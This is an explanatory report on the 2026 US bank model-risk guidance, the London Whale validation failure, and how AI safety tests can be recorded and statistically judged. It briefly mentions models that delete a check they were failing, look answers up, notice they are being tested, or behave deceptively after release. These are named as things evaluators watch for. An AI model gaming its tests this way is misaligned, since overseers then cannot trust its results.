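| Validation before first use | Expected, with the reasons recorded and other controls added if it isn't feasible | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first |
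| List of all models | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |

The new two-sentence paragraph on documentation mentions continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and managing repairs to models. It does not mention examiners, whom the 2011 text listed among the people good documentation helps.

The agencies also state that the guidance is not enforceable and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". This position is not entirely new, because the footnote cites general rules on supervisory guidance that the agencies adopted in 2021. Under an exception in the same footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or to operate in an unsafe or unsound way. So an examiner can't fault a bank merely for having no validation report on its loan model, but could step in if the lack of validation led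 the bank to lend recklessly.

The agencies expect the text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks generally do not need to use it unless they rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new text.

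### Is the lighter text better?

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the agencies drew on 15 years of supervision and feedback from banks, and wanted each bank to match its effort to its risks. This is reasonable, because a week a validator spends working on a model that forecasts branch visits is a week not spent on the loan model.

An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the old guidance was designed to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models at all. A bank that drops a slightly flawed loan model because validation is too slow may go back to relying on its loan officers' unvalidated hunches.

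The old text, SR 11-7, also had a legal problem. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that it was legally a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. Banks could fairly complain about examiners who treated all its recommendations as requirements.

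The same article sets out the objection that the agencies removed a framework and left bankers to settle many questions about AI on their own. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

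The agencies have a good case for dropping the annual review of minor models, but a much weaker one for relaxing documentation standards. Although they kept the power to act against unsafe practices, examiners need evidence to use it, and most of that evidence is in the bank's own files. Examiners will now find it harder to criticise a bank for keeping sparse records, or for anything those records fail to show. The agencies could have kept the old standard for a bank's most important models and dropped it for the rest.

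### Generative AI is left out

The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls these tools need.

The guidance therefore applies when a bank estimates defaults with an ordinary statistical formula, but not when it uses a language model to read each application and recommend a decision. This is strange because the language model is harder to understand and may give two different answers to the same application.

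In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

Meanwhile, examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for their examiners in September.

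On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, mainly for generative and agentic systems. The OCC used AI to help write the framework, which refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. Examiners are to consider what could happen if a system fails, how much it can do on its own and how closely people watch it. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

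The OCC's framework has separate parts on testing, documentation and independent challenge, but it sets no expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. A bank "may" write down what a system is for, what data it can reach and when a person has to step in. An examiner can ask for that document, but a bank that never wrote it hasn't broken any standard in the framework.

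### Other supervisors

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its own expectations in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. They cover keeping a list of models, governance, development, independent validation and limiting the damage from weak models. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, so the regulator knows whom to ask if a validation report is missing.

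Canada's guideline E-23, which its banking and insurance supervisor completed in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI. Its definition of a model also covers methods that produce "results", whereas the American texts refer to quantitative estimates. The Canadian wording therefore fits a chatbot that explains insurance policies to customers, even though the chatbot produces no estimate.

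In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and AI agents at all kinds of financial institution. Firms would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how strict the testing must be. This is close to what the American agencies want for ordinary models, which suggests that those agencies could have included generative AI without writing detailed rules for it.

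In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Their commissioners' association has drafted an AI evaluation tool, which is essentially a standard set of questions for insurers. It asks how much AI a company uses, how the company governs it, how its high-risk systems work, and what data go into them. An examiner could use it to discover that an insurer has 40 AI systems and test results for six. The tool doesn't tell the examiner whether those six sets of results are any good. (In the EU, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance also fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules.)

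In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 46% of UK firms reported that they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete understanding. The survey linked the partial understanding mainly to models from outside suppliers. It covered all types of AI, so the figures for generative AI alone could be worse. A validator can't assess the conceptual soundness of a model whose design the bank doesn't know, and has to rely on testing how it behaves.

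### The London Whale

Less than a year after the 2011 guidance came out, validation failed at JPMorgan Chase, then the largest bank in the United States. Traders in the London branch of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. These positions lost the bank at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

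JPMorgan limited the office's value at risk, which at the level the bank used is the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office went over its limit. Its staff thought the existing model exaggerated the risk, and they had been working on a new one. The bank approved the new model at the end of that month. Almost at once, the office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put it back under the limit without the traders selling anything.

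JPMorgan's independent review group did examine the model. According to the bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, the reviewers knew that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. They recorded this as a problem, and the office promised to automate the process. The reviewers approved the model anyway, and the office never finished the automation.

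Back-testing was also insufficient, because a proper test needed many months of records of the office's positions, which the office didn't have. According to the investigation, neither the reviewers nor the office's own risk staff objected. The reviewers were also under pressure to finish quickly, because the office wanted relief from its limit.

After the losses, the bank found an error in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, it divided the change of 2 by 10 and got 20%, when it should have divided by 5 and got 40%. The error probably halved the volatility that went into the model, and so lowered the value at risk.

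A few weeks of back-testing might have caught a mistake of that size. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the value-at-risk figure is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in 20. The bank would then expect four such losses in 20 trading days instead of one. Real gains and losses don't follow a bell curve exactly, but four such losses in a month should at least have prompted questions.

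In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the office's published average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. A Senate investigation in 2013 also criticised the OCC for failing to look into the office's repeated breaches of its risk limits.

The faulty model did not create the traders' positions, and the traders might have lost a great deal of money even with a correct one. But a correct model's figure would probably have stayed above the limit, so someone senior would have had to order the traders to cut their positions or give them written permission to continue.

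The reviewers had documented one of the main weaknesses before the losses, so better documentation alone would not have prevented them. The bank needed someone with the authority to refuse approval until it stopped using the spreadsheets. JPMorgan's validation was nominally independent, but the people who wanted the lower risk estimate got it by promising to fix the problems later.

The 2026 text drops the 2011 text's warning that spreadsheets built by a model's users were "particularly prone to model risk", and it excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets from the definition of a model. A value-at-risk model would still count because it rests on statistical theory, but JPMorgan's mistake was in simple arithmetic inside such a model.

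### Applying bank methods to AI safety

AI companies could adopt the banks' list of models almost unchanged. Under the 2011 guidance, the list should give each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, when the bank last updated it, who validated it, and how long it should remain valid. A variation that needs its own validation gets its own entry. A chatbot provider that kept such a list could tell a regulator which version its safety tests covered and which version customers are using today. Outsiders often can't work this out from public records.

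Effective challenge also applies to AI companies. A regulator could ask a company for every case in the past two years in which its safety testers delayed a release or forced a change. The answer would help show whether the testers have any influence, but it wouldn't be proof, since a company could delay a product for commercial reasons and credit the safety team. Outside evaluators of AI laboratories need the same influence, though they have different conflicts of interest.

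Comparing predictions with outcomes works for AI systems whose mistakes are discovered. A provider that predicts its fraud detector will wrongly block one payment in 1,000 can check that figure against customer complaints. Overrides are also useful, because if moderators keep reversing a chatbot's refusals, its developers have probably made it too cautious.

Checking predictions against outcomes works much less well for rare disasters. The loan model's validator had 495 defaults to check after one year. A developer that predicts its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon hopes to see no cases, and an absence of cases is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10 million conversations, the developer would need about 30 million conversations in a row without it. Someone would also have to check every conversation for a harm that might only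 become visible months later, somewhere else. Even a clean record may not last, because attackers study chatbots to find their weak points, which borrowers don't usually do with loan models.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that lacks the data to validate a model properly should document this, tell the model's users and the bank's senior managers, and compensate for the uncertainty with other controls. An AI developer could likewise state plainly that it has no outcome data on biological weapons, and restrict who can use the model for advanced virology. That would be more honest than presenting a test score as if it were a back-test.

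Models from outside suppliers are the other difficulty. Under the 2011 text, a bank should get evidence from the supplier about how it designed and tested the model, then validate its own use of the model. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a guide for examiners, also calls for the supplier's test results and a clear account of the model's limits. The 2026 guidance allows for cases where a bank never sees the code, the data or the method. In September 2026 the agencies also proposed new guidance on managing suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

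If a bank can't look inside a model, it can vary the inputs, compare the answers with another model's, and track its own results. This can work well for a credit score, a single number that the bank can check against defaults. These checks are much harder with a vendor's language model that answers customers' questions. The bank might test it on 2,000 questions about overdrafts and find no serious errors, but customers will also ask about divorce, debt collectors and what to do after a scam, which the test didn't cover.

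## Writing a test record that others can repeat

Suppose a bank asks its supplier's chatbot 2,000 questions about overdrafts and reports 99% of the answers as correct. A month later, an examiner asks the same questions and finds only 94% of the answers correct. The supplier may have changed the chatbot. The bank may have used different settings, accepted vague answers as correct, or left out the questions on which the software crashed. To find out which of these happened, the examiner needs a test record showing what the bank tested, how, under which settings and with what results.

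Much of the American advice on recording tests so that others can repeat them comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced AI models. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies and can't fine them for ignoring its advice.

Legislatures and courts can give that advice some force. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. An injured customer's lawyer could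 point out that the company ignored published advice on testing. Having followed the advice would strengthen the company's defence, though neither fact would decide the case.

### Test documents in the risk framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Measure covers testing, and several of its recommendations are about documentation.

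Measure 2.1 recommends documenting the test sets, the metrics and the tools that testers used. The imaginary provider whose chatbot refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests would file all 1,000 requests, its rule for telling a refusal from a failure, and the name and version of the software that sent the requests.

Measure 1.1 recommends recording the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure. For example, the organisation might write that it tested only single messages in English, so it doesn't know how the system behaves in Polish or after an hour of persuasion. A regulator should ask for this record early, because a missing test is much harder to notice than a flawed one.

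In 2024 NIST published the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which adapts its AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. One of its suggested actions is to avoid inferring what a system can do from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. To follow this, a provider could keep a table of its public safety claims and the test behind each one, though it would be hard to list a test that supports a claim as broad as "safe for the public".

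A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, may follow. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) lists a concept note for it.

The framework is general enough to apply to any organisation, so a provider could follow Measure 2.1 and still not record the settings an examiner would need to repeat its test.

### The three stages of AI 800-2

NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, goes into more detail. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks a system's answers to a fixed set of tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into three stages. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and adds advice for outside evaluators. The network's members are government institutes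 from nine countries and the EU.

In the first stage, the evaluator sets an objective and chooses a benchmark. The Network recommends defining exactly what the test should measure, then checking whether the benchmark measures that or only something related. A pharmacy chain might test its chatbot on questions from a pharmacists' exam. The results would show what the chatbot knows about medicines, but not how it responds to customers who write things like "can i take 2 of the blue ones". The evaluator should also read some of the benchmark's questions and consider whether the model could have seen them in training.

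In the second stage, the evaluator designs and runs the test, which usually takes some experimenting to elicit what the model can do. The Network says that experimenting on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for first attempts, 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With a 500-question benchmark, only 100 to 150 questions would count toward the final score. An evaluator with thousands of questions could use a much smaller share for adjustments.

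The evaluator should start with small runs to find bugs, then read transcripts to see how the model got its answers. It may have looked them up online or deleted a check it was failing. If the model mentions that it seems to be in a test, the evaluator should report this with the results.

The third stage, analysis and reporting, includes stating how uncertain the results are (NIST AI 800-3 covers statistical models for this), sharing details of the test, and limiting claims to what the test supports. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

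AI 800-2 is still a draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a second version by early December. The Network was still citing the first version in July.

NIST has meanwhile started other drafts on testing. In August it proposed a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people do a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since September, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

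### An agent that succeeds 70% of the time

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's structure but objects that it focuses on capability and gives too little attention to reliability. This gap matters most for agents, such as one that issues refunds to customers.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 customer-service tasks five times, and both succeed in 70% of attempts. The first agent completes the same 70 tasks every time and always fails the other 30. The second has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The chance that it completes a given task all five times is

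$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

so it does this for only about 17 of the 100 tasks. A company could use the first agent by sending the 30 difficult tasks to a person. It couldn't do this with the second, because any task might fail. A report with a single score of 70% would make the two agents look the same.

The Princeton University researchers propose measuring four aspects of reliability. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request or a software fault. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety is how much harm its failures do, with a deleted database counting as more serious than a badly formatted answer.

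The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. The models are also now at least a year old. Newer agents may be more reliable, but a provider would have to show this by repeating its tests.

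They also found that some of the unreliability came from mistakes in the answer key of one benchmark, a set of customer-service tasks. Because of these mistakes, an agent could be confident and correct but look overconfident. When they removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

They mainly recommend that NIST treat reliability as a theme throughout the guidance and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They ran each task five times, which costs about five times as much as running it once. The extra cost seems justified for an agent that will issue refunds unsupervised. Consistency matters less in a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because an attacker may need only one success. If the record gives the result of every attempt, a reader can work out both how often the model succeeded and whether it ever did.

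NIST has not answered the objection in a later draft. The Network leaves agent tests out of its guide and refers evaluators to the Princeton research, but it recommends several trials per question for the tests it covers.

### The fields of a usable record

Someone trying to repeat a test needs considerably more than the minimum record that Spain's AI supervisor recommends. The fields below draw mainly on the Network's advice, with the names and dates that regulators ask for:

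| Field | What to write down | What a reader can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the company that hosted it | Whether the test covered the product now on sale |
| System prompt, tools and filters | The full standing instructions, every tool, and which filters were on | Whether the model or something around it produced the result |
| Settings | Randomness, maximum answer length, reasoning effort and number of attempts | Whether different settings explain a different score |
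| Test items | The questions, who wrote them and when, and whether the model could have seen them | Whether the questions fit the claim, and whether the model had memorised the answers |
| Scoring | The marking rules, who or what applied them, and how often they made mistakes | Whether an answer marked as correct really was |
| Excluded and earlier runs | Every crash, repeat and discarded setting, with the reason | Whether the testers reported only their best result |
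| Raw logs | All inputs, outputs, tool use and marks | Whether the total is right, and whether the model cheated |
| Failures | Each failure, its type and how serious it was | Whether the failures are concentrated in one dangerous area |
| Dates and names | When the testers set the plan and ran the test, and who ran and reviewed it | Whether the plan came before the results, and whom to question |

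The record should name the company hosting the model because the same model can perform differently on different hosts. A host may compress the model to save money, or may limit how much text it can read at once. An examiner who tested the compressed version could wrongly conclude that the provider had exaggerated its score.

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Even at zero, the answers can vary slightly, for example because of how the host groups requests from different users. A second tester should therefore expect a similar score but not identical answers.

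The raw logs are the most useful field if the provider has withdrawn the model, because an examiner can no longer repeat the test but can still read the answers and mark them again. The logs should include the marks from any AI judge (a model that scores another model's answers). They should also label each run as final or debugging, so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

If the test questions are public, developers may train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would no longer measure anything useful. The public version of the record can therefore describe the questions and give only a few examples.

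### A record for the chatbot test

The provider of the imaginary chatbot could record its test of 1,000 dangerous requests like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether to release the chatbot. It must refuse at least 97% of dangerous requests (threshold set on 2 March 2026). |
| Model version | Chatbot 3.2, build of 9 March 2026, on the company's own servers |
| System prompt, tools and filters | System prompt 12 (attached). No tools. Filter 4 on. |
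| Settings | Temperature 0.7, answers of up to 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), one attempt per request, each in a new conversation |
| Test items | 1,000 requests in English, 50 on each of 20 topics. Six employees wrote them in February. The developers had not seen them. |
| Scoring | An AI judge marked every reply under the attached rules. Two people checked a random 200, of which the judge had marked 196 as refusals and four as failures. They agreed about the four failures and found four more among the 196. |
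| Excluded and earlier runs | Nine requests timed out and the testers sent them again. Three earlier runs, on 300 other requests, helped choose the system prompt. |
| Raw logs | All requests, replies and marks, including the timeouts, with the test code (attached) |
| Failures | 20 marked by the judge: 11 on poisons, four on stalking and one on each of five other topics. The four that the judge missed were also on poisons. In each, the chatbot refused and then named a poison anyway. |
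| Result | 980 refusals (98%) according to the judge. Probably about 960 (96%) after allowing for its mistakes. |
| Dates and names | Run on 10 March by H. Brandt. Reviewed on 12 March by S. Pillai, who did not work on the chatbot. |

The scoring entry changes the conclusion. The judge agreed with the two people on 196 of the 200 replies, or 98%, but all four of its mistakes were failures that it had marked as refusals. If it made this mistake at the same rate throughout, about 20 of its 980 refusals were really failures. The chatbot would then have failed about 40 times instead of 20 and missed the provider's 97% threshold.

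An estimate based on four mistakes is rough. People have not yet checked 784 of the replies the judge marked as refusals. One person could check them in about 13 hours at a minute each, which is little time to spend before a public release. If the record had included only the judge's score, it would have shown a pass, and nobody would have had a reason to check.

Anyone could repeat the test from this record and its attachments. A critic could also use the record to argue that the test was too easy. It shows, for instance, that the testers made only one attempt per request and never tried to persuade the chatbot after it refused.

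### What published results leave out

Published results rarely come with this much information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers with advice on evaluating AI and listed what a report should contain. They then built a tool that collects published results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, and shows which details are missing. It covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

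Their minimum for repeating a test was only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, they also required the test plan, its limits and the software that ran the test. Of about 50,500 distinct combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required detail, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. None of the agent results included the plan or its limits.

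Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported 0.0%.

The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The full list has 28 fields, including a benchmark's purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had documentation for about three of them (10.7%).

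Readers could seldom compare results from different organisations, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. The tool found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same metric, and the scores in 94 of them differed by more than its 5% threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't take into account, and a reader can't tell which ones without the settings.

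These figures describe the public record as the tool collected it. The databases may lack a setting that appears deep in a long system card. Some newer models don't let users choose a temperature, so an empty field isn't always an omission. Companies may also have much better records internally. The findings give regulators good reason to demand those records, because an official who relies on published scores usually couldn't repeat the tests.

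The tool has a summary view for regulators and other readers without technical training. If the settings are missing, it displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A regulator could ask providers to put equally plain statements in their own reports.

### NIST's draft documentation standard

NIST is also drafting a standard for the documents that providers publish about their datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out a template for each. NIST took comments on this draft, known as AI 300-1, until 16 September 2026. It will submit the finished text to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. That committee can propose the text to the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which may change it.

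The draft doesn't require a model's document to include any test results. The evaluation field is optional in the basic template and "recommended" in NIST's more detailed default version. A provider could identify its model, describe it briefly, give the licence terms and the document's version number, and still claim to follow the standard without reporting any tests.

The default version is stricter about datasets. If a dataset has an intended use, its document must explain how the provider checked that the data were suitable and what it found. The provider does not have to report its tests of the model it trained on the data.

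Amironesei and Dunietz keep the templates flexible because the templates have to fit every kind of model, from a spam filter to the most capable chatbot, and because some test results could help attackers. Long documents are also harder to read and keep up to date. But a provider with bad results has the strongest reason to leave an optional field empty.

A regulator could make optional fields compulsory by writing a profile, which adapts the templates to a particular use. Anyone may write one. A profile for hiring software could, for example, require shortlisting rates by age and the number of people tested. NIST states that the word "shall" in its draft has no regulatory intent, so the regulator would need a law of its own to enforce the profile.

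The draft covers datasets and models but not whole systems, because NIST considers the documentation of whole systems less mature. It therefore excludes filters that check a model's answers. The chatbot provider tested its model with a filter on, so a document that described only the model would leave out part of what produced the 980 refusals.

Some of the draft's advice on process would improve any test record. It suggests that specialists write up their work as they do it and a coordinator collect the pieces. The default version also recommends describing how the provider checked the document for accuracy, which may include who checked it and when.

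### Records after release

A test record describes a system under conditions the testers chose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers what organisations measure once people are using a system. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with people from industry, universities and government. The final report, which NIST published as AI 800-4 in March 2026, describes problems and open questions but doesn't set out a procedure for companies to follow.

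The report divides monitoring into six categories. A pharmacy chain with a chatbot on its website might keep these records:

| Category | A record the pharmacy chain might keep |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Scores on the same 200 questions every week |
| Operation | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | A survey of whether customers understood the advice |
| Security | Attempts to see other people's prescriptions |
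| Compliance | Checks against privacy and pharmacy rules |
| Large-scale impact | Whether fewer customers ask a pharmacist about side effects |

The weekly questions are the easiest to connect to the original test. If the score falls from 97% to 91% in a week when the chain changed nothing, the supplier may have updated the model. The questions won't reveal problems nobody thought to test for, so the chain also needs complaints and a sample of real conversations.

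Rao and colleagues list several obstacles to good monitoring. Companies share too little information about incidents, so one chain may not hear about a fault that another has found. Deceptive behaviour by a model and gradual declines in performance can be hard to detect. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

The logs may also be spread across several companies' computers. Suppose the chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine. The pharmacy chain has the conversation, the chatbot's provider knows which system prompt and filter were in use, and a third company, which hosts the model, knows which version answered. An investigator needs all of this to identify the system that made the mistake. If each company had logged the version numbers and the time, the investigator could find the matching test record and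 see whether anyone had tested the chatbot on children's doses before its release.

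## Judging whether the results support the safety claim

A provider can pass every test and still have too little evidence for its safety claim. Suppose a company makes a phone app with an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Its testers send the assistant 300 questions, and two pharmacists read every answer and find none that could injure a customer who followed it. The company wants to offer the app nationwide and tells the regulator that the assistant is safe.

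### What a clean result can show

An AI assistant that fails none of its test questions may still fail sometimes. If it gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000, it has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 questions without a failure. The regulator therefore needs to know the highest failure rate that is plausible given the result.

Suppose the assistant fails on a share $p$ of all questions, and the questions are independent, so that its result on one tells the testers nothing about its result on another. The chance of a clean result on $n$ questions is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to find the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

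$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 300 questions finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no failures, so this result is decent evidence that the rate is lower. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Doctors have the same problem with new operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember the 3/n rule whenever they read about an operation with no complications so far. The rule works for samples larger than 30. For example, a surgeon who has operated on 60 patients without a death can't rule out a death rate of 3/60, or 5%.

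The more familiar way to calculate an error bar assumes that averages follow a bell curve. When a test of 300 questions finds no failures, this method gives 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that the true failure rate is certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that these error bars are usually much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. A regulator who sees "0% ± 0%" in a report should ask for the upper limit on the failure rate instead.

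A few failures raise the limit quickly. With one harmful answer in 300, it is about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many people use the app. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the number of failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. If customers ask a million similar questions a day, a rate of 1% means up to 10,000 harmful answers a day. The true number could be zero, but this test can't rule out 10,000.

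To bring the limit down to one harmful answer a day, the company would need to test three million questions and find no harmful answers. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would take 50,000 hours to review them all, or nearly 30 years of full-time work.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a shortcut that makes a rare failure more common and then works back to its normal rate. In one run, the estimates came within a factor of three of the measured rate for 30 of 35 targets. The tests used a small model trained to write secure code and counted a return to the insecure version as a failure. A program can recognise that kind of mistake, but dangerous medical advice comes in many more forms, so the company couldn't yet rely on this method for its app.

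### Thirty questions asked ten ways

The 1% limit assumes 300 independent questions. Suppose the testers wrote 30 templates, such as "Can I take X with Y?", and filled each with ten pairs of medicines. If the assistant handles one question from a template well, it will probably handle the other nine well too, so the second answer adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. It converts the 300 related questions into the number of independent ones that would be worth about as much:

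$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{300}{1+9\times 0.5} \approx 55$$

Here $m$ is the number of variants of each template, and $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template. It ranges from 0, where one result doesn't help predict the other, to 1, where all ten variants pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, the test provides as much information as about 55 independent questions, and the upper limit is 3/55, or about 5%.

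The 0.5 is an assumption. The company can't calculate the correlation from this test, because every answer passed and there is no pattern of failures to examine. The choice makes a large difference:

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of questions | Upper limit | Harmful answers a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 158 | about 2% | about 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 55 | about 5% | about 50,000 |
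| 1 | 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |

The company could estimate the correlation better by looking at the failures of an earlier, worse version of the assistant. If they were spread evenly over the templates, the correlation is probably low, but if nearly all of them were in two templates, it is high. The imaginary chatbot that refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests had more than half of its failures on one topic, poisons, so its 1,000 requests also provided less evidence than 1,000 independent ones would.

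Adding more variants hardly helps. If the testers filled each template with 100 pairs of medicines instead of ten, they would have 3,000 questions, but at a correlation of 0.5 these would be worth only 59 independent ones. The testers would learn far more from 270 new templates with a single question each. When a provider reports thousands of test questions, a regulator should therefore ask how many were written from scratch.

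### What five random answers reveal

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of the answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ random samples is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a failure occurs in 10% of answers, an official who reads five sampled answers has a 41% chance ($1-0.9^5$) of seeing it. The chance drops to 5% for a failure that occurs in 1% of answers. The official would need to read 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure, which is nearly all the answers in a 300-question test.

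A fault in the test is easier to catch. If the software cut half of the answers short before the pharmacists read them, an official who read five answers chosen at random would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one shortened answer.

### The benchmark and the questions beyond it

The company could also be unclear about what its result describes. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the testers could have asked.

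If a company tests a model on 300 questions, the results show how well it did on those questions and can be used to estimate how well it would do on that kind of question in general. A regulator nearly always wants the estimate, because customers won't limit themselves to the company's 300 questions. The estimate is also less certain, because another set of 300 might have been harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show that either is better at that kind of question in general.

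Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating the uncertainty in test scores, using 22 advanced models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). One common method averages the scores and calculates a margin of error from how much they vary between questions. Its margins were valid for generalised accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

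They also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model. It produced similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower margins, but it requires more assumptions, which a provider that uses it should state and check. The method can help with the checking by flagging questions that look faulty.

NIST's research summary, *New Report*, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about a small table of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models tended to give consistent results when a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder than others. The logic problems were more alike in difficulty, but a model was more likely to get the same one right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

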